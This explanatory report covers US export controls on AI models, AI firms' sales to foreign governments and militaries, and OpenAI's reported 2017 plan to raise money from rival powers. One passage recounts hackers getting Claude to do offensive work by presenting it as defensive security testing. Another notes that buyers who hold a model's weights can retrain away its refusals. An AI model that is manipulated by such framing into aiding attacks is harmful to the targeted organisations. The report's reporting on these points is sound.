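# Export controls on advanced AI systems and sales to rival great powers

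## What does it mean to export an AI system?

Export controls are laws that govern what may leave a country and who abroad may have it. They apply to physical goods as well as software and technical knowledge, which can be sent by email. The modern American system began in 1940, when Congress let the President control exports of military equipment, and became a comprehensive peacetime system with the Export Control Act of 1949, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021).

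Makers of powerful AI systems sell to governments, some of which are rivals. In 2017, executives at OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, reportedly discussed getting world powers, including China and Russia, to bid against each other for a future AI system. Whether any law would stop such a sale depends first on what the seller hands over.

The core of an AI model today is a file of numbers called weights. A legal summary on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' notes, describes them as the numerical parameters that help determine the model's response to an input. Finding the right numbers takes a great deal of computing power, but copying them takes almost none. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without asking its developer.

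Suppose a vendor in California has a general-purpose model that is good at programming, translation and analysis. The U.S. Defense Department and a customer in China both want it.

### Four ways to sell one model

| Form of sale | What the buyer holds afterwards | Can the vendor watch the use? | Can the vendor limit it? | Can the vendor end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights | A file to run, copy and alter | No | By contract, and by refusals trained into the model, which the buyer can remove | No |
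| Installation on the buyer's computers | A working model inside the buyer's own network | Only if the buyer allows a connection | By contract and trained-in refusals | Not directly; it can withhold updates |
| Remote access | An account, and the answers received so far | Yes | Yes | Yes, at once |
| Adaptation to the buyer's task | A tuned model, as a file or behind an account | Depends on where the tuned model runs | Same | Same |

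A vendor that sells the weights outright gives up nearly all its influence. It can write limits into the contract and train the model beforehand to refuse certain requests. But the buyer can retrain the model on computers the vendor never sees until the refusals disappear. If a Chinese customer passes the weights to an army unit, the vendor may never find out.

Installing a model on the buyer's machines suits customers with secret networks, but it may leave the vendor with little control. The best evidence comes from a lawsuit involving Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In late 2024 the company put Claude on a platform run by the contractor Palantir and cleared for data up to "secret", as Scientific American reported. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it cannot see, control or shut down its models once the Pentagon deploys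 them. Anthropic had a motive to argue this, because the Pentagon had labeled it a supply chain risk on the ground that it interferes in how the military uses its technology, and a company can hardly interfere with models it cannot control. The claim is still plausible, since an isolated network has no connection to the vendor. It is also awkward for Anthropic, whose usage policy forbids autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, because the company must rely on the contract and whatever it trained into the model to enforce that policy. An American court can at least hear a dispute over a Pentagon contract, but a vendor would have far less recourse against a Chinese ministry.

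After installation, the vendor keeps some influence through updates. The National Law Review reports that US government evaluators placed one leading Chinese model about eight months behind the American frontier in May 2026, and in July judged another comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. Anyone can download such models. If that gap holds, a copy of the vendor's model that is never updated would lose its advantage over free alternatives in well under a year, so a buyer who wants to stay ahead has to return to the vendor for updates.

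With remote access, the weights stay on the vendor's servers and the customer sends requests over a network, usually through an API (a connection that lets one program call another). The vendor can log requests, refuse some of them and close the account. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to China's Communist Party, according to AI Spectrum India's *Anthropic reaffirms US defence commitment after cutting off China linked access*. Anthropic gave this figure in a statement meant to show its loyalty to American defense, where it also said it had shut down state-sponsored cyberattacks that tried to misuse its models. So hostile users do reach these services, and monitoring helps only if the vendor notices them in time.

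The vendor's government can also order it to cut off access. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend foreign access to two new models, and at that month's G7 summit President Macron of France warned about suppliers whose government can cut off access "from one day to the next", according to the National Law Review. This risk is probably a foreign army's main reason to insist on its own copy of a model.

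Adaptation means training the model further on the customer's data, or connecting it to the customer's databases and equipment. In the well-documented cases, the builders needed no help from the original developer. The United Arab Emirates' K2 Think and the current version of Singapore's SEA-LION are both built on Qwen, a family of models whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba publishes. A vendor that does the adapting itself sells skilled labor along with the model, and arms rules cover labor as well as goods.

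### How the controls work

The main American rules for dual-use items (goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses) are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them. An exporter applies the rules by working through a series of questions.

The EAR cover everything located in the United States and every item of US origin, wherever it is now, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.3 Items subject to the EAR*. They also cover some foreign-made software that contains controlled American software. The California vendor's model is plainly covered, and a foreign company's product may be too if it incorporates the vendor's software.

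The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (text of January 2025) defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". Sending a model's weights to a server in Shanghai qualifies, whether the vendor calls it a sale of a copy or an installation. Remote access fits the definition poorly, because the customer in Shanghai receives answers while the weights stay in California. Commerce nonetheless required licenses for foreign access in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, so a vendor cannot assume that remote access needs no license.

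An export can also happen without anything crossing a border. If the vendor lets a foreign engineer in its California office see controlled technology or source code, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Object code, the machine-ready form of a program, is exempt, and model weights do not clearly fit either kind of code. When Commerce wrote a control entry for the weights of the most advanced models in January 2025, it classified them as technology and exempted permanent employees of companies from a list of friendly countries, which implies that showing the weights to other foreign staff would have counted as an export. Commerce stopped enforcing that rule four months later.

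The exporter then checks the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and one or more reasons for control, such as national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (as of January 2026) sets out these reasons, and a table called the Country Chart shows which of them require a license for each destination. At this step, the license requirement depends on the item and the destination, and hardly at all on the buyer's identity.

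End-use controls fill that gap. They let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a license because of who will use an item or for what purpose, even when the list alone would not require one. In its overview, BIS names nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons work, military and military-intelligence users, certain supercomputers, and companies on a blacklist called the Entity List. A vendor breaks the military rules if it ships an item without a license while knowing that the item is meant for a forbidden use. These rules also apply to resale abroad and to transfers inside the buyer's country, so they still cover a copy of the weights in places where the vendor can no longer see it, though it is unclear whether anyone could detect a breach there.

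BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company without issuing a general rule. It sends the company an "is-informed" letter saying that specified exports need a license because they pose an unacceptable risk of military use. BIS may give this notice orally if it sends a signed letter within two working days. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, received an is-informed letter in April 2025 about exports of its H20 chip to China and took a $5.5 billion charge. The National Law Review notes that Nvidia's filing to investors is the only public record of the letter.

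Needing a license is not the same as being unable to sell. BIS publishes the attitude with which its officials read applications, and the wording matters a great deal:

- Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the license unless they find a reason against it. The January 2025 rule promised this for advanced chips going to friendly countries.
- Case-by-case review starts from no fixed answer. Commerce moved one class of Nvidia chips for China to this footing in January 2026, on condition of nine certifications.
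- Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to overcome an expected no. This is the standard for items that need a license because a Chinese military user will get them.
- A policy of denial is firmer still, and it applies to the Russian military, with an exception for ordinary food and medicine.

These rules have one very large exception. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* (up to date as of August 13, 2026), technology and software made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution are not subject to the EAR. Posting them on a public website is enough. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* explains that patents and ordinary university courses also count as public. The military end-use rules cover only items subject to the EAR, so neither they nor the control list applies to published items.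 If the California vendor posts its weights online for everyone, both its customers and their countries' armies can download them without an export license, but the vendor may need a license to send the same file privately to the customer in China.

If a model's license restricts redistribution, its weights may not count as published. BIS also restricts what Americans may do to support foreign military intelligence, so publishing weights does not make it lawful to send engineers to help such agencies use them. The exclusion for published material is itself a government choice, and the same section keeps some items under control even after publication, including certain encryption software and computer files that let a machine tool produce a gun. Commerce could try to write a similar exception for AI weights, though it could do little about copies that people abroad had already downloaded.

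### Weapons have their own rules

Weapons fall under a separate system, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations or ITAR. The State Department runs it through its Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, under the Arms Export Control Act. (The dual-use rules rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Treasury Department administers a further set of limits, economic sanctions, and the Defense Department helps to evaluate license applications.)

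Under the arms export rules, anyone who wants to export an article on the United States Munitions List, or provide a related "defense service", needs State Department approval for any foreign customer unless an exemption applies (eCFR, *General Policies and Processes*, up to date as of August 6, 2026). The rules also set a general policy of denying licenses for arms exports to certain countries (FindLaw's copy, January 2025). The United States has barred arms sales to China since 1989, and the State Department added Russia to the denial list in March 2021 after finding that its government had used chemical weapons (Federal Register, 2021).

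Most general-purpose AI models are probably not weapons in this sense, even when an army buys them. If the exporter is in doubt, the State Department decides case by case, based on the item's form, function and performance, and the history of its design and use. A model that drafts memos for a supply office has little in common with anything on the Munitions List. A version that the vendor has tuned to guide missiles is much closer to a listed item, and a model that matched the performance of a listed military system could also qualify.

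The rule on services may apply to the vendor sooner. Under eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service* (up to date as of June 8, 2026), a defense service includes assistance to foreign persons in the design, development or engineering of defense articles. Assistance includes training, in the sense of teaching people. So the vendor's engineers could commit an arms violation by helping a foreign army build the model into a drone, even if the model itself remains an ordinary dual-use item.

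Arms rules are also stricter in smaller ways. For a deemed export under the EAR, only the engineer's most recent citizenship or permanent residency matters. Under ITAR, every citizenship the person has ever held matters, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. An engineer who was once a Chinese citizen and is now Canadian is therefore treated as Canadian under the EAR, but as both Canadian and Chinese under ITAR. The State Department can also revoke a license without notice on foreign policy grounds, and its Blue Lantern program monitors what buyers do with exported arms. It is hard to see how inspectors could check on an exported file the way they can count rifles in a depot.

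### Whose military is an adversary's?

American law uses narrower categories than the everyday term "adversarial military." The vendor's Chinese business can fall into one or more of them, depending on the customer.

The broadest category is customers in embargoed countries. Country Group D:5 of the EAR lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, so even a Chinese hospital falls into this category. This alone doesn't forbid a sale, but it makes a refusal more likely when the item needs a license.

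"Military end user" is a narrower term. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* (text of December 2024) defines it as the armed services, the national guard, the national police and most government intelligence bodies, along with any person or company whose activities are meant to support military end uses. A military end use means building an item into weapons or other military equipment, or using it to help develop, produce, operate or maintain them. So a private software firm in Shenzhen can be a military end user if its business is maintaining radars for the navy. The rule applies to every item subject to the EAR for Russia and Belarus, but only to a specified list of items for Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua and Venezuela.

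Military-intelligence end users are the intelligence and reconnaissance arms of the armed services or national guard. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* (text of February 2025) names the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department and Russia's GRU among them. Supplying these users with any item subject to the EAR, even ordinary office software, requires a license, and applications face a presumption of denial. The same rule covers their offices in third countries.

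BIS revises these definitions often. The history note under the military end-user rule lists five rulemakings between March 2022 and August 2024, so anyone relying on the wording should check for later amendments.

All three categories describe adversaries of the United States and do not depend on whether the customers are rivals of each other. If the California vendor sold its model to the armies of India and Pakistan, it would be supplying both sides of a long and sometimes violent conflict, but neither country is on the lists in the two military rules. The vendor would still need State Department approval for anything on the Munitions List, and BIS could still intervene under its other powers.

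## Why do AI companies sell to many states, and why do some refuse rivals?

An AI company would have an ordinary commercial reason to sell its model to both India and Pakistan. It pays the large cost of training a leading model before it has any customers, and that cost is the same however many countries buy. Each additional customer adds little cost beyond the computing it uses, so almost any market that pays more than that helps cover the cost of training.

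Suppose, with invented figures, that a model costs $2 billion to train, and that each national market brings in $300 million over the model's life and uses $120 million of computing. Each market leaves $180 million toward training, so the vendor falls just short of its training bill with eleven markets and makes a profit with twelve. But the vendor also has to pay for the next model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft paper on national AI supply, estimates that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. If the next model costs two and a half times as much and the markets stay the same size, the vendor needs 28 markets to cover its training.

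A company's incentive to sell to many states depends partly on the form of sale. A buyer that receives a copy of a model's weights runs the model on its own computers, so the extra sale costs the vendor almost nothing. With remote access, every customer uses some of the vendor's chips, so when chips are scarce, sales in a new market may only replace sales in an existing one.

Anthropic's costs are unusually well documented because the company published a prospectus in October 2026 ahead of a share listing. Its revenue rose to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 from $1.16 billion a year earlier, while its spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Each additional dollar of revenue came with about 44 cents of additional computing cost. That figure includes training, so serving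 customers alone probably cost less. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that computing spending equaled 55% of revenue, down from 201% a year earlier. It also cites a New York Times tally of Anthropic's agreements for computing power, chips and data centers, worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade. Some of those agreements are conditional, but the company has to book much of the capacity years before it knows how much customers will use, which gives it a strong reason to look for more customers.

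Anthropic has a weaker financial reason to look for more countries because much of its growth has come from existing customers buying more. Customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier were spending roughly $900 by September 2026. Over 30% of the Global 2000, a ranking of large companies worldwide, each generated at least $100,000 in revenue for Anthropic in a year, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. That count probably includes many foreign firms, though it doesn't show how much of the revenue comes from abroad. Anthropic also has about $131 billion on hand, by the commentator thezvi's count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It gains from each new market but can afford to turn one down.

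### What governments want from these sales

Foreign governments are eager buyers, partly because they fear being cut off. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defense, and that the developer's home state can withdraw this access within days. The June 2026 order to Anthropic cut off government users in allied countries without warning. Few countries can afford to protect themselves by training their own models, since the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. Woodward and Rogoyski think smaller states can realistically control where a model runs, what data it uses and who governs it.

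Vendors have built products for this demand, usually an American model running in a local data center. This protects a ministry's data from foreign courts and cable cuts better than a server in Virginia would. It does much less to address the fear of depending on the United States, because the next model still has to come from there.

The American government also wants its companies to sell abroad to friendly buyers. In the US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), the under secretary for international trade ties America's lead in AI to its ability to export to allies. The reason is probably switching costs. Once a health ministry has built its records system around one supplier's models and trained its staff on them, switching is slow and expensive, so an early sale can secure a market for years. Chinese companies including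 Huawei are competing for the same customers in Europe and Latin America, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*.

### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI's current program for governments is nearly the opposite of the bidding war that its executives reportedly discussed in 2017. In May 2025, the company launched OpenAI for Countries, a partnership for states that prefer "democratic AI rails", which it runs in coordination with the US government (OpenAI, 2025). Its first goal was ten projects with individual countries or regions.

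A partner country gets help building data centers on its soil, a version of ChatGPT adapted to its language and public services, and a national start-up fund that combines local money with OpenAI's. In return, it invests in expanding Stargate, the data-center project that OpenAI announced with Oracle and SoftBank in January 2025. This eases the chip shortage because the customer helps pay for the computers it will use. It also raises foreign money for the fixed costs of the business.

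OpenAI's security paper for the program lists three principles: to extend its technology leadership, to build an international coalition around US-built democratic AI, and to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. Under its terms, nobody gets access to the models without OpenAI's direct approval, and the company reviews each new model before deployment because some may be too risky for certain sites. OpenAI therefore keeps much of the control it would have under remote access, even though the site is in the partner's country, and the partner does not get a copy of the weights to use as it likes.

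The first agreement was with the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, and the company expected 200 megawatts of it to start running in 2026. The UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate's American sites. OpenAI's partners include Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank and the Emirati company G42, and OpenAI thanked President Trump for making the deal possible. The word "democratic" evidently refers more to the supplier than to the customer, since the UAE is a federation of monarchies.

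Other countries have signed up for much less. In 2026 the company added programs for education, health, skills training, disaster response and cybersecurity, as it explains in *How countries can end the capability overhang*. Singapore joined the education program that May (OpenAI, 2026). The number of partner countries is therefore a poor guide to how many have, or will have, a powerful model running on their territory.

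### The American AI Exports Program

The US government has its own sales program. President Trump's Executive Order 14320 told the Commerce Department to promote complete packages of American AI, to extend American leadership and make other countries less dependent on AI from adversaries. Commerce took applications from April to June 2026 and received 78. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department named 33 winning consortia on November 16. By then it had renamed the program the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" short for "Super Intelligence".

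The main terms are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026):

- A package must cover five layers, namely hardware, data systems, models, security, and applications for particular fields (defense is among the examples).
- At least 51% of the hardware's value should be American, though Commerce may accept less.
- The owner of the model must normally be at least 51% American-owned and controlled. An open-weight model with other owners can qualify if an American company deploys and supports it, but never if its developer is from a "country of concern", a legal category for adversaries.
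- No member, subcontractor or local partner may be based in a country of concern or controlled from one.
- In exceptional cases a foreign company may supply the model or most of the hardware, but only in a package for its own country.

American commercial diplomats offer foreign buyers a menu of the chosen packages. The sellers can also get faster review of their export licenses and priority referrals for federal financing. Selection is not an export contract, and Commerce guarantees neither a license nor a loan, as The Free Press Journal reports in *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. Nineteen companies lead the 33 groups. Commerce also announced a second route, due to open on November 30, for groups formed for a single foreign deal that supply only the layers it needs.

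These terms restrict suppliers far more than buyers. Commerce describes its intended customers as allies and partners, but it can approve a package for any foreign market if it judges the sale to be in the national interest. It prefers markets where a buyer is choosing between American technology and an adversary's. A Chinese ministry would be a very unlikely customer, if only because no Chinese firm could install the system. Two states that are friendly to the United States but hostile to each other could both buy from the same range of packages, and each sale might count as a success for the program.

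The program may do little to change who sells to whom. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned in June that the program could approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, a business software company and one of the winners, fits that worry fairly well: it says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The rollout was also slow and at times confused, according to Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026). The first selections were made only in November 2026, so it is too early to count sales that would not have happened without the program.

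### Giving the weights away

Chinese developers reach many countries without signing contracts with them by releasing model weights that anyone can download. American companies such as Meta pioneered the release of open weights, but Chinese firms such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead it, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Users who run a downloaded model on their own computers don't have to pay the developer for each request, so the developer gives up revenue that a closed model could earn.

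The most plausible reason to accept this loss is adoption abroad. Programmers get used to a free model, write tools for it and build national products on it, as the makers of K2 Think and SEA-LION did with Qwen. Chinese companies may also find it hard to sell remote access to foreign ministries that don't want their data on Chinese servers, but a ministry can run a downloaded model on a network it controls. A government worried about being cut off also has good reason to like a downloaded model, because nobody can take it back. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one hedge for smaller states, but warn that it is politically exposed.

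Companies that publish their models' weights probably lose only part of their revenue. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and few customers own enough hardware to run it. Moonshot can publish the weights and still charge the rest for access to its own servers. This account infers the companies' motives from the effects of publication, and their actual motives may well differ. Moonshot and Alibaba could also want prestige, recruits or customers in China. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that the absence of ChatGPT there helped local models to grow.

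### Why turn down a paying customer?

The most obvious reason to refuse is legal, since an American vendor may need a license to sell to a Chinese or Russian customer and may not get one. But some vendors also refuse customers whom the published export rules would probably let them serve, especially when the sale is for remote access.

Anthropic's rule on Chinese-controlled companies is the clearest case. Its terms already barred use from inside certain countries, including China, but Chinese companies kept gaining access through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred any organization controlled through ownership by an unsupported country, wherever it operates. This includes any firm more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from those countries. A Singapore company with a 60%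 Chinese parent therefore loses access even if all its staff and servers are in Singapore. The rule also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, which calls it the first such change by a major US AI company. OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China at the time, but that restriction was based on the customer's location.

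One of Anthropic's reasons was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, so a subsidiary's work with Claude might end up serving the army. Another was that customers could use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, to compete with American companies worldwide. That reason is partly commercial, because a developer would have cause to refuse a customer able to copy its product and compete with it even if no army were involved.

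It is uncertain how much revenue Anthropic lost by refusing these sales. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) puts the amount at stake in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's announcement contains no figure. The company later claimed a similar sum, but it had an incentive to make the sacrifice look large. If the true amount was $300 million, it equaled about 6.5% of the $4.6 billion that Anthropic earned in 2025, but less than 2% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The loss was significant for a young company, though growth elsewhere soon made up for it. A vendor with slower growth might have decided differently.

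Reputation is harder to separate from the other motives. Anthropic lobbies for strong export controls, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called publicly for technological sanctions on China, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes. Asking Congress to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies while selling Claude to their subsidiaries would have embarrassed the company. More than half of the Fortune 500 spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and some of those companies would presumably object to sharing a supplier with China's armed forces.

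AI companies also depend on their home government, which buys AI systems, licenses exports and now promotes chosen sellers abroad. The Pentagon showed how much this matters when it labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk over the company's limits on American military use. A sale to the Chinese army would surely bring a worse response. Developers also need Washington's goodwill to build data centers in other countries. In its security paper, OpenAI says that it works with the officials who oversee export controls so that its foreign partnerships comply.

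A refusal in the terms of service works only as well as the vendor can identify its customers. In the month it announced its ownership rule, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it later attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how the hackers got Claude to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive security testing, then used it for an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organizations. The rule keeps out companies that declare their ownership honestly and makes access harder for the rest.

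### Terms for military customers

American developers no longer refuse work simply because it is military. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI accepts both offensive and defensive military operations, reasoning that the line between them depends on purpose and context. It will not support the use of force "without appropriate human judgment and accountability". But a person need not approve every action of a weapon, provided that people have made informed decisions about the type of target and set limits on time and area. OpenAI may also support targeting systems after closer scrutiny.

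Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons looks stricter than OpenAI's. Both companies reject mass surveillance, but OpenAI's ban covers only a government's surveillance of its own population and other people within its jurisdiction. OpenAI's principles can therefore allow spying on foreigners abroad if it breaks none of the other limits. OpenAI also concedes that it may see little of what a customer does in highly sensitive settings.

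OpenAI expects to do military work with the United States and its allies, and to give priority to important partners. Allies do not qualify automatically, because the company also weighs democratic government, respect for human rights and independent oversight. It may suspend a partner that keeps violating OpenAI's principles. But it admits that some important allies do not fit well into a framework based on democracy, and in those cases strategic alignment can count in their favor. OpenAI publishes no list of eligible armies. It expects its decisions on particular cases to set precedents, which it promises to share internally.

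Under these principles OpenAI would have to turn away the Chinese and Russian militaries, because its stated purpose is to stop authoritarian states from gaining an advantage over democracies. Anthropic's ownership rule also excludes them. Neither policy addresses sales to two acceptable customers who are enemies. OpenAI asks whether a government is accountable and whether a use is lawful, and two hostile neighbors could both meet those criteria. The company could still refuse one of them because of "the specific risks of the proposed deployment", but its principles don't require it to consider how the sale would affect the other.

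## What was OpenAI's "countries plan"?

In 2017, OpenAI's leaders discussed raising money from rival governments with the promise of a future general AI. People inside the organization called this the "countries plan". No sale took place, and OpenAI did not yet have a general AI to sell. It was then a nonprofit laboratory of about 60 people who were training AI agents to play video games, five years before the release of ChatGPT.

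Most of the public information about the plan comes from *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in the New Yorker in April 2026. The plan is one episode in a long article that is mainly about whether Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tells the truth. In *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) count it among the article's national security concerns, along with Altman's dealings in the Gulf. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal wrote a separate account, which the Greek newspaper To Vima carried. They interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic but name no source for this episode.

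### From arms control to fundraising

In 2017 Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise on policy and ethics. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how to avoid a catastrophic AI arms race. The plan was for OpenAI to build a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body, which Farrow and Marantz compare to NATO. In the Journal's version, the coalition would partner with the US government first. On the Offline podcast, transcribed in StationLM's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies* (2026), Marantz said OpenAI wanted a Baruch Plan for AI, after the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected.

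Greg Brockman, a co-founder and now president of OpenAI, reportedly took a different idea from the presentation. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. According to Farrow and Marantz, Brockman then suggested that OpenAI could profit from the rivalry between major governments, China's and Russia's among them, perhaps through a bidding war. Money was a concern at the time because the laboratory depended mainly on Elon Musk for funding, and he left early the next year.

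Amodei asked which governments Brockman had in mind. To Vima reports that Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, to avoid destabilizing the world order. Amodei thought selling general AI to Russia and China was close to treason, and he considered quitting.

Hedley hoped the idea would go away, but Farrow and Marantz write that executives seemed to grow more excited about it. Someone laid out the plan at a company meeting, where a junior researcher remembers thinking it was insane. Executives also discussed the plan with at least one potential donor. They dropped it later that month, after several employees had talked about leaving.

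The episode probably lasted weeks, in the fall of 2017. Landymore writes in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan to Pit World* that the plan ended "months later", but he is retelling Farrow and Marantz's story, so their wording is better evidence.

Hedley, a colleague of Altman's, believes that Altman cared more about losing staff than about the risk of a war between great powers. This is his interpretation of Altman's motives, but resignations would have worried any manager in Altman's position, because OpenAI had few assets besides its researchers and had just laid off 10% to 20% of its staff.

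### Who would have bought, and what?

The accounts all include Russia and China among the possible customers, but they differ on the rest of the list. Hagey and Jin presumably mean the five permanent members of the Security Council, which are the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. That list would have left out India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons but no permanent seat.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who joined OpenAI years later, gave a shorter list of countries when he spoke to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024. He had heard that OpenAI's leaders once planned to "fund and sell" general AI by starting a bidding war between the governments of the United States, China and Russia. He added that this was before his time and that he hadn't seen the memo. He brought up the story because it reminded him of an argument people were making in 2024 that if the United States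 refused to build AI with the Gulf states, they would turn to China.

These differences matter because an auction and a sale to all the nuclear powers are nearly opposite plans. An ordinary auction has one winner and leaves the losers facing a rival who has the system, while selling to every nuclear power would, at least in theory, leave none of them behind. Marantz also heard about a version like this, and in StationLM's transcript he describes it as an attempt at mutually assured destruction, in which every country would hold an equivalent arsenal and nobody would dare to attack. Two sets of reporters therefore found a stability argument behind the plan. Brockman probably did make that argument, though it may have been a bad one.

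It is also unclear whether governments would have been buying a product or funding a laboratory. Hedley spoke of selling to Vladimir Putin, while Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director, spoke of funding. Clark said that Brockman's aim was to set up a "prisoner's dilemma" in which every nation had to fund OpenAI, because holding back would be "kind of dangerous". In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Clark may have been using the term loosely, but the threat he describes is that a government that didn't pay would have to worry about the ones that did. He doesn't say what a paying government would have received.

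The two versions may have been similar in practice. A government that "bought" general AI in 2017 would have been paying for research in the hope of getting access later, and one that "funded" OpenAI would surely have wanted something in return, most obviously access to the result. The form of that access would have mattered a great deal once a system existed, but none of the accounts suggests that the executives got as far as considering it.

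### How strong is the evidence?

Farrow and Marantz cite both interviews and documents from the time, but in their passage on the plan they attribute every quotation to a person, so readers can't check the participants' memories against the wording of the documents. The best-known line, that it worked for nuclear weapons so why not for AI, is Hedley's summary of what the thinking "seemed to be", and nobody has shown that Brockman said it.

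| Claim | What it rests on | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories and international coordination | Hedley himself; the Journal's unnamed sources | Strong, and undisputed |
| Brockman proposed raising money from rival powers | Several interviews and records from the time; Hedley and Clark by name; the Journal's sources | Strong for some version of the idea |
| China and Russia were possible customers | The same interviews and records; the Journal's sources; Aschenbrenner's hearsay | Fairly strong |
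| There would be a bidding war | The same interviews and records, but with a "perhaps"; Aschenbrenner's hearsay | Moderate; Brockman denies it |
| The aim was to make refusing to pay dangerous | Clark | One named witness, describing another man's aim |
| Executives grew more enthusiastic | Several people involved, and documents | Moderate; OpenAI denies that anyone took the plan seriously |
| The plan came up at a company meeting | An unnamed junior researcher | Moderate |
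| Executives discussed it with a potential donor | Farrow and Marantz, who identify neither the donor nor their source | Limited |
| Talk of resignations ended it | Farrow and Marantz; Hedley; the Journal on Amodei's own thoughts of quitting | Good for the talk, weaker for its being the cause |

Aschenbrenner may have heard the story from the same people who later spoke to the New Yorker, so his account can't count as independent confirmation. It does show that the story was circulating almost two years before Farrow and Marantz published, which makes it unlikely that anyone invented it for their article. His account also suggests that a memo exists, but it is unclear whether that memo is among the documents Farrow and Marantz reviewed.

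Some spoken retellings are bolder than the printed article. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow drops the article's "perhaps" and describes a plot, considered at the highest levels of the company, to sell general AI to the "highest international bidder". He adds that the plan was never carried out, and Marantz says in the same program that they are talking about hypotheticals.

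The plan's best-known critics were close colleagues, and two of them now benefit when OpenAI looks reckless. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against* points out that Clark now heads policy at Anthropic, a competitor. Amodei, who had hired Hedley, runs Anthropic and has privately likened OpenAI to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product.

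Marantz raised this problem himself on the podcast. He said that he and Farrow had tried hard to identify where rivals were using them to spread smears, but that the countries plan was different because everyone in the room "basically agrees" that some version of it happened. If he is right, the most important evidence comes from Brockman, who has strong reason to deny the plan entirely but apparently denies only part of it.

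### OpenAI's denial

OpenAI says the description of a scheme to set governments against each other is "ridiculous". According to PC Gamer, the company maintains that nobody took any such plan seriously and that, at most, people discussed high-level ideas about "what potential frameworks might look like to encourage cooperation between nations".

Part of this is certainly true, since Hedley's presentation was about cooperation and the discussion started there. Marantz himself says that a noncompetitive vision turned into a fundraising pitch over time, so people who remember different meetings could honestly remember different plans. The Journal's reporters also write that the idea was only "briefly batted around", which fits OpenAI's version better than the New Yorker's account of growing excitement.

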